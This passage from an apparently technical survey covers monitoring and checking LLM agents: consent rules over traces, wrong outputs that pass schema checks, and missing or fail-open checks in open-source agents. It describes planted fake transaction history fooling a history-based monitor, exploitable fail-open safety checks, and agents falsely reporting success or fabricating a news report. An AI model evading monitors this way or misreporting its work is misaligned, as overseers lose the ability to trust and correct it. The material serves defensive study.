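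Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that each raise an alarm if an action is risky and no approval came before it. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so each rule simply flagged every action it counted as risky. The researchers conclude that a list of keywords would have given the same results, since a program can identify those actions by looking for words such as "send" or "delete" in the tool's name. None of the benchmarks recorded when events happened, so the researchers could test their rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves.

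Three monitors raised alarms on the same 347 STAC attacks: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and an independently written monitor. Their agreement confirms that they evaluated the formula correctly, but correct evaluation can't make up for approvals missing from the trace.

The approvals are missing because of how the benchmarks work. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes. STAC has more conversation, but only 3 of its 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, whose policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before a change to the data. But τ-bench has no labeled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

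The monitor improved where the traces contained useful history. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced "no payment without approval" with "no payment to an account that has not appeared in earlier transactions". Alarms on harmless runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

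A monitor that relies on history is vulnerable if an attacker can add to that history. For example, planted text that looks like a past transaction may make an unknown account appear familiar. In one test, 94% of the banking runs that the monitor would have flagged got past it this way. The researchers then changed the monitor to accept account numbers only from the results of lookups that the agent had actually made. None of the planted text worked after that, and the other results did not change. The two versions gave identical verdicts on runs without planted text, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

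Kekatos and colleagues recommend that every recorded event have twelve fields, including the time, the approval it relies on, the state before and after, and how far the source can be trusted. A company that writes its own harness can record all twelve. No benchmark yet measures how much better a monitor that uses these fields would be at stopping attacks than keyword matching.

### When approval arrives as text

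The worked example used a trace that contains an event called "approval". In many companies, the manager just answers a message instead. Suppose the agent has asked for permission to pay invoice 17, and a program has to determine whether the manager's answer counts as approval.

| Manager's answer | Approval of invoice 17? |
|---|---|
| "Go ahead" | Yes |
| "Go ahead once the warehouse has counted the goods" | Not yet |
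| "Go ahead and send me the details first" | No |
| "Go ahead", after the agent asked about two invoices | Unclear |

A search for "go ahead" accepts all four. Even keyword lists for tool names, which are much simpler than conversation, go wrong. Kekatos and colleagues at first counted "ack" as a sign of acknowledgment, and it matched tools for the messaging service Slack. In the STAC conversations, a loose keyword search found approval language in 70 of the 483 attacks, and a stricter one found it in 39.

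A language model can read the messages instead. *MENTOR* uses one to label text for its temporal rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar program, TemporalGuard, that turns each message of a conversation into statements a monitor can check. The monitor applies its rule exactly, but it relies on the model's labels. If the model wrongly labels "send me the details first" as an approval, S becomes true and the payment goes through without an alarm.

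The reliability of a consent rule depends on which model judges whether the customer agreed. In the Agent-C experiments, the rules required the agent to call a tool named "action_confirmed" before making a change, but this call recorded only the agent's own claim that the customer had agreed. An agent that misread the customer could therefore reach 100% conformance and still act without permission. Ferrando does not accept a model's statement as evidence of approval, and in the incident tests, an approval that the agent only claimed in its report did not count.

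People don't always agree about when an assistant has permission to act either. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that accepts one invitation for a user and adds that it will accept future ones whenever the calendar is free. The user never responds to this offer. When the next invitation arrives, the answer marked correct in the benchmark is to ask first. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark's answers in 88% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether an assistant may act without confirmation if it states its assumption.

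A monitor can get the order wrong even when its formula is correct and every message is interpreted correctly. Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve the original invoice, the supplier's correction arrives, and the agent updates the record. The manager, who has seen only the original, then answers "go ahead". In the trace, the approval comes after the change, so S is true and the monitor allows the payment, even though the manager approved the old version.

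The approval event therefore has to include the version that the manager saw. The safest way to create it is to put a button beside the invoice and have the harness record the manager's identity, the invoice number and the version. If the company wants to accept written answers, a model can suggest which message approves which invoice. Ordinary code can then confirm that the message came from the manager, that it answered a question about this invoice, and that the version in the question is still current. If the model flags a message as unclear, the harness should ask the manager again, because answering takes a few seconds and a wrongly recorded approval could cost the company 1,440.00.

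## Wrong outputs that pass every check

A payment can be wrong even if it has the right format, follows a genuine approval and agrees with every total. A locally well-formed error is a wrong value or action that satisfies every type, range and format rule applied to it. *Gecko* (2026), a paper on a simulator for tool calls, uses the term "semantic error" for a call that fits the schema but does not suit the task. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) measures a "wrong-valid-schema rate", the share of outputs that fit the schema but fail a test of correctness.

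Whether an error passes every check depends on which checks are in place. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to switch off a user's automatic email replies. It sent the text "False" instead of the Boolean value false. The tool raised no error, but many programs treat any non-empty text as true, so the replies stayed on while the agent reported success. A strict type check would have caught this error, but it would not have caught the agent switching off the replies of a colleague with a similar name.

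### What makes each error invisible

| Error | Example | Why it looks right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but existing record | The agent matches the invoice to another supplier's order | The order number is real |
| Plausible wrong value | The agent records 1,404.00 instead of 1,440.00 | The amount has the usual form and size |
| Scope error | A customer wants two bowls, only one with avocado, and gets avocado in both | Both bowls are on the menu |
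| Omission | The agent leaves out the last line of a long invoice | Every line it did record is correct |
| Stale data | The agent uses last year's price list | The price was once correct |
| Misread intention | The agent pays an invoice that the manager only wanted to see | Paying invoices is part of its job |
| Self-consistent fabrication | The agent invents a delivery note that matches the invoice | All the fields agree |

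Choosing the wrong record is a common mistake even for strong agents. Liu and colleagues gave agents 420 office tasks in a simulated company and examined the 101 failures of one of the best agents, which used the model Kimi K3. When the database ended up wrong, the agent had chosen the wrong record or entered a wrong value in 60% of cases and had left out a change in 28%.

A wrong record can also spoil later steps that are otherwise correct. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), an agent had to update an existing incident report. Its search failed, so it assumed that the report did not exist. It created a new one and based the rest of its work on that wrong report. In a task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), agents had to register a company as a customer. Some registered the company's contact person instead, which made all the later financial records wrong.

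Plausible wrong values are a particular problem with language models. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) compares models with a rule-based program that extracts facts from test reports. The program did badly when a report's layout changed, but its failures were easy to see because it returned nothing, while the models returned plausible wrong values. For example, one report mentioned a limit of 65 g and emergency stops, so a reader might conclude that the test aborts at 65 g. In the measurement files, the abort lines were at 81.83 g and 129.69 g.

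Omissions become more common as documents get longer. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems that extract data from business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those with more than 50. On long documents, the systems mostly dropped whole records instead of misreading them. A reasoning error can also cause an omission. In *OfficePrism*, an agent had to list the employees in an investigation whose contracts would end before December 31, 2025. It left out one employee because it treated October 29 as later than December 31.

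Stale data often sits beside the current version. The tests in *Era by Eon* (2026) include a company with an old planning project and a live one, both of which seem to answer the same question. The agent has to notice evidence in the records of which data is current, such as the date a project stopped changing or how long a price is valid.

An agent can misread a user's intention even when the instruction is clear. In *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), a user asked an agent to book a meeting with a colleague if the colleague had any overdue tasks. The colleague had two unfinished tasks due that day but none overdue, and the agent booked the meeting anyway. An agent can also weaken a request to the nearest documented value, as in the search for certified pre-owned cars.

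Internally consistent fabrications are the hardest to detect from the output alone. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes four mechanical checks for records of decisions, such as the release of an image for a campaign. A false record can pass all four because its truth depends on something outside the record. Similarly, a trial balance doesn't detect accounting errors that cancel each other out.

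Models may rarely break rules that only compare parts of their own output. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) had nine OpenAI and Anthropic models fill in forms under several such rules, including one that a stated count must match the length of a list. Breaking one of these rules was not the main cause of any of the 1,126 failed attempts. Verma did not test whether the forms' contents were correct.

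### Restaurant orders that fit the schema

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) used OrderBench, a set of 300 restaurant orders, to test how often a valid output is wrong. For each order, the model had to return the items with their sizes and changes, record any allergies or dietary needs, and decide whether to accept the order, ask a question or reject it for safety. A program compared every field with a known answer.

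Li ran four models with downloadable weights, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. These are the results with enforcement:

| Model | Fits the schema | Completely correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

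An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepted but should have stopped, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy or an item that is not on the menu. All such errors came from five of the ten order categories. Gemma 2 2B, by far the smallest model, made this mistake in 125 of 150 cases.

Enforcing the schema made little difference to correctness. GPT-OSS 120B was completely correct in 83.0% of cases without enforcement, and the difference between that and its score with enforcement could be chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, enforcement raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 68.7% to 100%, but the share that were completely correct rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, an increase that could also be chance.

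The score is strict, so it overstates the number of harmful errors. GPT-OSS 120B failed 56 of the 300 cases, but only four of those failures involved a wrong decision about whether to accept the order. In 19 of the 56, the order conflicted with the customer's diet, and in most of these the model correctly declined to accept it but got another field wrong.

Ordinary code could prevent many of the unsafe acceptances. One customer asked for a burger with pineapple, which the restaurant does not offer as an addition, and a gate that checks orders against the menu would reject it. A gate could also compare the noodles' ingredients with the customer's allergies, if the model recorded them.

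When given the order "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado," Qwen3 30B returned two bowls with avocado. Checking the output against the menu can't catch this error, because the restaurant can make both bowls and another customer might well want them. On the 30 orders that tested this kind of scope (which items a modifier applies to), GPT-OSS 120B was correct in 70% of cases, Qwen3 30B in 7% and the two smaller models in none.

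### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on a wider range of material. In the main test, a model received a few paragraphs of text, a question and a schema, and had to return the answer as a structured record. One question asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, and the record had to include both directors' names and nationalities.

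Sixteen models fit the schema in more than 97% of the 5,000 text records but got 17 to 25% of the values wrong. (Singh and colleagues give the range as 17 to 31%, but in their results the 31% comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which fit the schema in only 85.8% of records.) GPT-5.4 almost never broke the schema, yet 17.5% of its values were wrong and only 48.6% of its records matched the answer completely.

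Some of these errors are harmless. The scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong if the answer is "American", and a correct list in a different order also loses points. With partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7%. Other errors would matter, such as when a model recorded a product's target market as ages 25 to 35, though the meeting transcript gave it as 15 to 35.

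The best score was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings, although every model received the scanned documents and meetings as text too. Enforcing the schema changed three models' scores on the meetings by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

### How far these rates carry over

The rates in both benchmarks are probably too high for current models. OrderBench used small or medium-sized models, and Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could. More capable models do much better on similar work:

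| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (*WorkBench Revisited*) | Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% completed |
| Business documents (*ExtractBench*) | GPT-5.5, as a coding agent | 93.6% score for correct values |
| Business documents (*ExtractBench*) | Claude Opus 4.8, as a coding agent | 87.1% score for correct values |

On the office tasks, Claude Fable 5 caused unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9% of cases, compared with 26% for GPT-4 in 2024. But the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller also point out that a real inbox is far messier than their simulated one. The best agent solved only 76.4% of the 420 tasks in *OfficePrism*.

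Better models are more likely to use the information they have, but that does not help when the information is missing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on requests such as canceling a reservation for a named passenger. When the search showed one reservation but reported a total of two, all three models always looked at the second and never canceled either without asking. When the search returned the first reservation with no sign that a second existed, they canceled it in 93 to 100% of runs, almost exactly as often as when there was only one.

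### The argument from indistinguishable cases

No check can catch every locally well-formed error. The argument has two premises:

1. A check's verdict depends only on its inputs.
2. Two cases can give a check the same inputs even though the users want different things.

The check therefore treats the two cases alike, so it must either allow the error in one or block the correct action in the other. For example, one customer asks for two vegan bowls with avocado, and another asks for two with avocado in only one. A model sends the kitchen the same order for both customers, two bowls with avocado. No check that reads only the order can accept the first and reject the second. Ferrando's point about monitors that receive identical traces is the same argument applied to sequences of actions.

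Some checks, such as a reviewer model, give random verdicts. The argument still holds, but for probabilities. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* proves a version for agents that can look things up. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking the user anything when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. If every permitted lookup returns the same results in both cases, then

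α₁ = α₂

The proof is by induction on the agent's moves. The first move has the same probabilities in both cases because it depends only on the instructions, which are identical. If that move is a lookup, it returns the same result in both cases, so the next move also has the same probabilities. This continues until the agent acts or asks. If the lookups differ slightly between the cases, α₁ and α₂ differ by at most ε, the largest difference between the cases in the probability of any set of possible transcripts.

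A second result is that if the two cases are indistinguishable, an added check lowers α₁ and α₂, the rates at which the agent acts in each case, by the same amount. The check can be a line in the prompt, a gate or a second model that reviews the transcript. Suppose an agent acts 90% of the time in both cases, and a new check lowers this to 60% when two records match. The check also lowers the rate to 60% when there is only one record and nothing is wrong.

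An experiment with 36 older agents found this pattern after researchers added a line to the prompt telling agents to ask whenever a description fit more than one record. When only one record matched, the line reduced how often most agents acted by more than 20 percentage points. But when a second record matched and the search hid it, no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points from its rate with one match, so the line made agents more cautious without helping them tell the two cases apart.

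Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *p* be the share of indistinguishable cases in which the action is wrong, *H* the harm from a wrong action and *B* the cost of blocking a correct one. Blocking all these cases is better than allowing them if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If 2% of the actions are wrong, *H* has to be more than 49 times *B*. A payment to the wrong company might meet that condition, but an unwanted slice of avocado would not.

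The argument applies only when the check's inputs are fixed, so a check that misses a particular error might still catch it if given more information.

### Adding the source text

If the check can read the customer's message as well as the order, the two avocado orders no longer look the same. But ordinary code would struggle to interpret "only one with avocado", so the programmer probably needs a model to make the comparison. That model can make the same mistake as the first.

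Checking that an extracted number appears in the source needs no model, but it misses a real number taken from the wrong place. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had seven models extract measurements from 18 papers on a heart-muscle protein. The models got the measured values right in at least 99% of cases, but correctly identified which preparation of the protein the researchers had used in only 80.7%. Searching the paper for a measured value would confirm it even where the model had attached it to the wrong preparation.

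The model can also report where it found each value so that a person can check it quickly. Zhang and colleagues measured how often systems returned both a correct value and its location. The best system was LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, which is made by the company they work for. It scored 84.9% when it had to give the right page, but only 46.4% when it had to locate the exact words. It cost 8.1 cents a page, compared with at most 1 cent for a single call to a general model, but its values were also more accurate.

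Even the full text leaves some cases indistinguishable. Two managers can both write "pay the Miller invoice" and mean different Millers.

### Asking the user to confirm

The harness can restate the order to the user, who is the only person who knows what they meant. Before sending the order, it could ask, "Two vegan bowls, both with avocado?" The customer who wanted avocado in only one would say no. The harness should build the question from the actual tool call, because a model that writes the summary itself might describe the correct order while sending the wrong one.

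The question also has to mention the detail that separates the possible cases. For example, answering yes to "Is this your account, Yara?" doesn't identify the account if both customers are called Yara. In the customer-service test with two matching customers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not have identified the account, and none followed an answer that did.

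Questions can also reveal private information. When the lookup returned both customers with their house numbers partly hidden, older agents often read out the choices, naming the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations. The researchers then changed the lookup to return no account until the customer gave a matching street address. Agents then couldn't reach the wrong account, as long as customers knew their address and told the truth. With this change, agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when no second customer existed.

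The main drawback of confirmation is that it takes the user's time. If an agent asks about every action, people may start saying yes without reading. The harness can limit the questions to actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

### A second reading by another model

A second model that reads the same text has no new information about what the user wanted, so it can't tell apart cases that the text doesn't distinguish. It can catch errors where the first model misread information in the text. In the study by Romanov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one difficult paper, while Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. Comparing their answers would have revealed a problem, but not which model was right. Disagreement can also expose human mistakes. The researchers found errors in their own data, including a wrong temperature, when almost every model's answer differed from it.

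As in the bookkeeping tests, different models can make the same mistake. In *SaaS-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all registered the wrong kind of customer, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error. Because models from the same family share mistakes, Zhang and colleagues used models from different families to prepare their answer key and had a reviewer settle disagreements.

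A second reading roughly doubles the cost of the model calls, and somebody has to resolve each disagreement.

### Comparing several runs

Running the same model several times is simpler. Romanov and colleagues had each of the seven models read every paper five times. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in only some, and 4.4% were wrong in all five.

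Comparing the runs would flag the 19.2%, and might also flag some of the 4.4% if the wrong answers differed. The rest of the 4.4% would look completely reliable. About one in five of the values that a model got wrong at least once were wrong every time.

Taking the majority answer helped unstable models most. Kimi K2.6 scored between 78.4% and 80.2% in four of its five runs and 95.2% in the other, while the majority answers scored 89.0%. GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 96.7% in single runs and 96.7% with the majority answers, a gain that may not justify five times the cost.

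Comparing repeated runs does not catch errors in indistinguishable cases. When the search hid the second reservation, Claude Opus 5.5 canceled the visible one in every run, so the runs would have agreed. The harness also has to compare proposed actions before any tool runs, because five runs that each send a payment would pay the invoice five times.

### Which checks catch which errors

The table shows whether the main kinds of check catch each of the seven classes of error. Type checks miss all seven by definition. Each "sometimes" entry gives the condition under which the check works, which usually requires information from outside the model's output. The last two rows show errors outside the seven classes for comparison.

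| Error | Type | Precondition | Postcondition | Cross-field rule | Order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but existing record | Missed | Sometimes: another record contradicts it | Sometimes: the result does not match the request | Sometimes: the record's name and number disagree | Sometimes: the earlier approval names a different record |
| Plausible wrong value | Missed | Sometimes: the company's records contain the right value | Sometimes: the harness compares the result with the approved value | Sometimes: the value appears in an equation | Sometimes: the earlier approval states the value |
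| Scope error | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes: the customer also gave a total | Sometimes: the user must first confirm a restatement |
| Omission | Missed | Sometimes: the source gives a count | Sometimes: the harness knows what should exist afterwards | Sometimes: the source prints a total | Sometimes: the agent may not finish until it has acted |
| Stale data | Missed | Sometimes: the data has a version number or expiry date | Sometimes: a newer copy is available | Sometimes: the record contains both the date of use and the expiry date | Sometimes: the rule limits the time since the last lookup |
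| Misread intention | Missed | Sometimes: code can test the user's condition, such as "overdue" | Missed | Missed | Sometimes: the user must first confirm a restatement |
| Self-consistent fabrication | Missed | Sometimes: another system should have a matching record | Sometimes: the agent claims a change that the harness can look up | Missed | Sometimes: the trace contains no lookup that could have supplied the facts |
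| The text "False" instead of the value false | Caught | Missed | Sometimes: the comparison distinguishes text from logical values | Missed | Missed |
| Payment before any approval | Missed | Caught | Missed | Sometimes: the record contains both dates | Caught |

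## How completely working agent systems are checked

A program can contain many checks and still lack the one it needs. Suppose the harness confirms before every payment that the amount is positive. Counting checks would make the payment step look protected, but the agent could still pay the wrong supplier or pay before the manager approves. Two studies from 2026 examined this problem in working software. One compared the checks in 40 open-source agents with the checks those agents need, and the other followed a single agent that had thousands of tests.

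### Why code does not reveal a missing check

A programmer can list a program's checks by reading its code, but *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't show which checks are missing. A reviewer must already know that the payment step should compare the supplier with the order to notice that it never does. Reading the code first makes this harder, because the reviewer then tends to overlook the same checks the code omits.

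A check in an agent's code can mislead a reviewer. The coding agent Codewhale looks for a certain marker in the model's reply and runs the text after it as a Python program. This check shows that the reply contains code, but not that anyone approved running it. The documentation also calls the feature "sandboxed", although the code runs without a sandbox.

### A contract written without seeing the code

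Weng and colleagues found 496 call sites in the 40 agents. A call site is a place where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. For each one, they compared an expected contract, the constraints that the call needs, with an implemented contract, the constraints that the program actually has. Both contracts cover preconditions, instructions in the prompt and postconditions. Four AI agents did the work, each with access to different material:

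1. The first agent reads the code and describes what the call has to achieve. Every statement must remain true if a programmer replaces the current prompt format, parser and checks.
2. The second agent sees only this description. It works out how the call could fail and writes constraints to prevent those failures. Each constraint needs a concrete example of a failure that would occur without it, and must not reject any legitimate reply.
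3. The third agent sees only the code and lists the constraints that it contains.
4. The fourth agent compares the two lists and decides whether the program satisfies each expected constraint.

For the invoice agent, the description might be "pay each approved invoice once, to the supplier that sent it". The second agent could infer from this that the harness must check the approval, the supplier and any earlier payments, even if the code checks none of them.

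Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments. They did not see the code when they judged whether the descriptions were neutral and whether the expected constraints followed from them. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Measured by Cohen's kappa, it was only 0.33 for the neutrality of the descriptions and 0.60 for the expected constraints. The researchers explain that kappa can be low when reviewers accept almost everything, as they did here.

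The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions as not neutral, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The choice of constraints is a bigger source of uncertainty, because an expected contract is a judgment about what a program should do, so other analysts might have chosen somewhat different ones.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

Code at 82% of the call sites checked something both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 sites with a usable expected contract (5.3%) satisfied all of it. This standard is strict because an average site had five or six expected constraints. Even if each constraint independently had a 90% chance of being satisfied, only a little more than half of the sites would be complete. The median site satisfied one third of its contract, which is a fairer measure of how much was missing.

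Overall, the programs failed to satisfy 63% of the expected constraints. In most of these cases, they checked the right property, but only for some values or in some situations. Constraints with no counterpart in the program made up 15% of the total.

Weng and colleagues found that the programs they studied failed to satisfy 72% of the postconditions they needed, even though the programs tested 97% of the postconditions among their existing constraints in code. The researchers counted 557 constraints that extract or tidy text and 479 that handle errors and retries, but only 114 that compare a value with a list or range. A reply can therefore pass the parser and still name a tool that the program never offered.

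Some missing checks would be easy to write. In 27 of the agents, the researchers found 268 rules about the form of a reply that appeared only in the prompt, although code could have checked them. For example, TradingAgents, a financial analysis program, prompts a model to choose at most eight market indicators from a list and use their exact names. The code checks only that the reply contains a tool call, but it could also count the indicators and compare their names with the list.

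Programs did not check model outputs more thoroughly when more was at stake. Almost half of the outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code, and 73% of these never reached a person. Of the call sites that produced such outputs, 5.8% satisfied their whole contract.

The researchers sorted nearly all of the 1,697 gaps into ten patterns, including these six:

| What the program does | Gaps | Example |
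|---|---|---|
| Calls the model without checking the input | 330 | Continue does not check the prompt before the call |
| Accepts a reply without checking its content | 253 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| Checks only part of the format | 249 | STORM writes an empty section into an article |
| Treats a failed check or invalid reply as acceptable | 146 | Gemini CLI allows an action when its policy check fails |
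| Carries out an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | Goose accepts the names of tools that it did not offer |
| Applies a check on only some paths | 101 | SWE-agent enforces one action per reply for only one reply format |

The researchers judged 17% of the gaps to be exploitable. Small code changes stopped the original version of every exploit that had worked in their tests. The 17% excludes gaps whose only effect is a failed run or a lower-quality result, so it does not measure how many gaps could let a silent error through.

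In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness in 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87.3% had ordinary software tests, but only 5.1% had tests that try to manipulate the agent, for instance with planted instructions. In 152 projects, an agent could do similar things by several routes, such as a command line and a plugin, so a control on one route might not cover another. Dai and colleagues counted the practices visible in each project's files but did not measure how well they worked or how often the reviewers agreed.

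### A topic filter that approves unclear answers

STORM, a program that researches a topic and writes an article about it, uses a model to reject unsuitable topics. The prompt tells the model to answer "Yes." if the topic is appropriate, or "No." followed by the reason if it isn't. The code then tests whether the reply begins with "No" and approves the topic if it does not. Here is what that test does with some possible replies:

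| Model's reply | Filter's decision |
|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approves |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | Rejects |
| "no, the input violates reason 2" | Approves |
| "This topic is not appropriate." | Approves |
| "I can't help with that." | Approves |
| "Nothing is wrong with this topic." | Rejects |

For the last four replies, the filter approves a topic that the model never accepted. As with the manager's approval, the wording of the rule matters. "Reject if the model says no" lets every unclear reply through, while "approve only if the reply is exactly 'Yes.'" blocks them. The stricter rule would sometimes block a suitable topic because the model left out the period, but the program could then ask again. Neither rule can check whether the model judged the topic correctly.

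### When a failed check counts as approval

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety feature that fails open. Before a tool runs, the feature uses a model to check whether the call complies with a security policy. The model can return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The feature returns "allow" if the request fails, if the reply is empty or if the program can't parse it, and five of its six possible exits allow the call.

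Gemini CLI has two more guards that would block the action if the check reported an error, but no error reaches them because the feature has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval. The fail-open gates that Reddy and colleagues built at least recorded each crash. A safer design would return "unknown" as a separate verdict, so that the harness could block a payment but still allow a harmless search.

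A check can also work correctly and still have no effect. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy code can reject an action, but the code that carries out actions never reads the rejection.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in one agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and writing daily summaries. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which each test a small piece of code, and 827 declarative checks, which compare the system with written rules. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every test and check passed. The failures remained silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

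A person reading the assistant's output was the first to notice about 70% of the failures, for example because a summary looked shallow or the previous day's analysis had not arrived. The tests caught none of the 22 failures, but Wu counted only incidents that automated checks had missed. Wu does not say how many other errors the tests caught.

Sixty-seven of the checks never ran their own code. The program that ran them looked for the code in one field of a file, but these checks had it in a field with another name, so the program ran empty code instead, which always succeeded. This continued for months, until the operators broke a rule on purpose and no alarm followed. In another incident, an automated tool added a new validation step to eight jobs but left out a line that the step needed. The step crashed in all eight, but a fail-open guard skipped it each time and every test passed.

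These results come from one system. Its owner classified the incidents with help from the AI model that had helped build it, and no independent reviewer checked the classification. Wu also notes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

### An error page that became a news report

Wu calls an error "fail-plausible" if the system turns it into fluent, believable and false output. In one incident, a nightly job was supposed to find connections among about 290 notes:

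1. A malformed character in one note cut short a request to a model.
2. The server rejected the request and returned an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging code printed this message to the output that the next step read as data, so the message was saved among the findings.
4. A second model call looked for themes in the findings and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models.)
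5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine report.

No such crisis had occurred. In terms of Hoare triples, step 4 started even though the earlier steps had not established its precondition, that the findings came from the notes. An ordinary program might have crashed on the error message, but the model made up a story based on it. The most important fix was one instruction that sent log messages to a separate output. A check that each finding cites one of the notes could also have stopped the report.

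### Checks written before and after an incident

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to find out how much the checks had helped. The checks in place beforehand would have prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. In 12 cases, the old checks had failed because nobody had anticipated that kind of problem.

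In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate part of the human reader's work. The program searches the assistant's output for signs of past incidents, such as error codes in a news summary. It caught all six known examples, as expected, since its rules were based on past incidents. It raised no alarm on four correct outputs, but it also missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication. It raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, so the accuracy of its alarms there is unknown. The program could not have detected 16 of the 24 incidents Wu had labeled by then, because they left no false text in the output. It also had ten silent failures of its own. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a report and then described the report as cut off.

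A check written after an incident can catch new errors if it states a general rule. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examined 109 silent failures in conventional software that runs across many computers. In 73% of cases, an existing test covered the behavior that failed, but often only with particular inputs or settings. The paper also presents a program that infers general rules from the tests developers added after earlier failures. These rules detected six of seven failures introduced 9 to 34 months later.

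General rules can also come from tests that developers wrote before anything went wrong. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that must delete a temporary record when the user who created it disconnects. The original test checks this for one record with a fixed name. The researchers' program turns the test into a check for any temporary record and runs it on the live service. Checks made this way detected 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced, and most of the original tests were much older than the failures. Neither experiment involved AI agents, whose rules may be harder to infer.

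Together, the two agent studies suggest that programmers should write down what each model call must achieve before release and derive checks from that, without looking at the existing code. After an incident, they should also add a check for the whole class of error. But Weng and colleagues did not measure how often their gaps cause wrong results in ordinary use, and Wu did not test whether a contract written in advance would have prevented any of the incidents. A contract for a model call would not cover some of Wu's incidents because they had nothing to do with a model's reply. For example, one finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule.

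In one of Wu's later incidents, for about five months, two jobs passed unsupported options to the program that stores notes. The program threw away each note's content, stored the name of the first option instead, printed "recorded" and returned a success code. This produced 327 useless notes, which other jobs then used to write their summaries. A test that one job can save a note would have missed the problem in the other, but a general rule that the harness reads back every stored note and compares it with the original would have caught the first bad note.

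## Assertions written by models, and how to test them

Writing an assertion for every model call takes time, and an agent may have hundreds of tools. Programmers have good reason to let a language model draft the assertions, since it can draft one in seconds.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) points out that checks written by a model inherit the problems of the models they are supposed to check. A second model could review the assertion, but its review would need checking too. Only evidence from outside the models can settle whether the assertion is right, such as an invoice whose total somebody has confirmed. Assertions in ordinary code at least give the same result every time on the same input, so a programmer can test them before relying on them.

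### Two ways an assertion can be bad

An assertion can reject a correct output (a false alarm) or accept a wrong one. The table shows the results of applying four assertions to the example invoice, a correct invoice taxed at 5%, and the example invoice with its total misread.

| Assertion | Correct, 20% tax | Correct, 5% tax | Total misread as 1,404.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total = net × 1.2 | Accepts | Rejects (false alarm) | Rejects |
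| Total is above 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts (missed error) |
| The absolute difference between net + tax and the total is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts (missed error) |
| Net + tax = total | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

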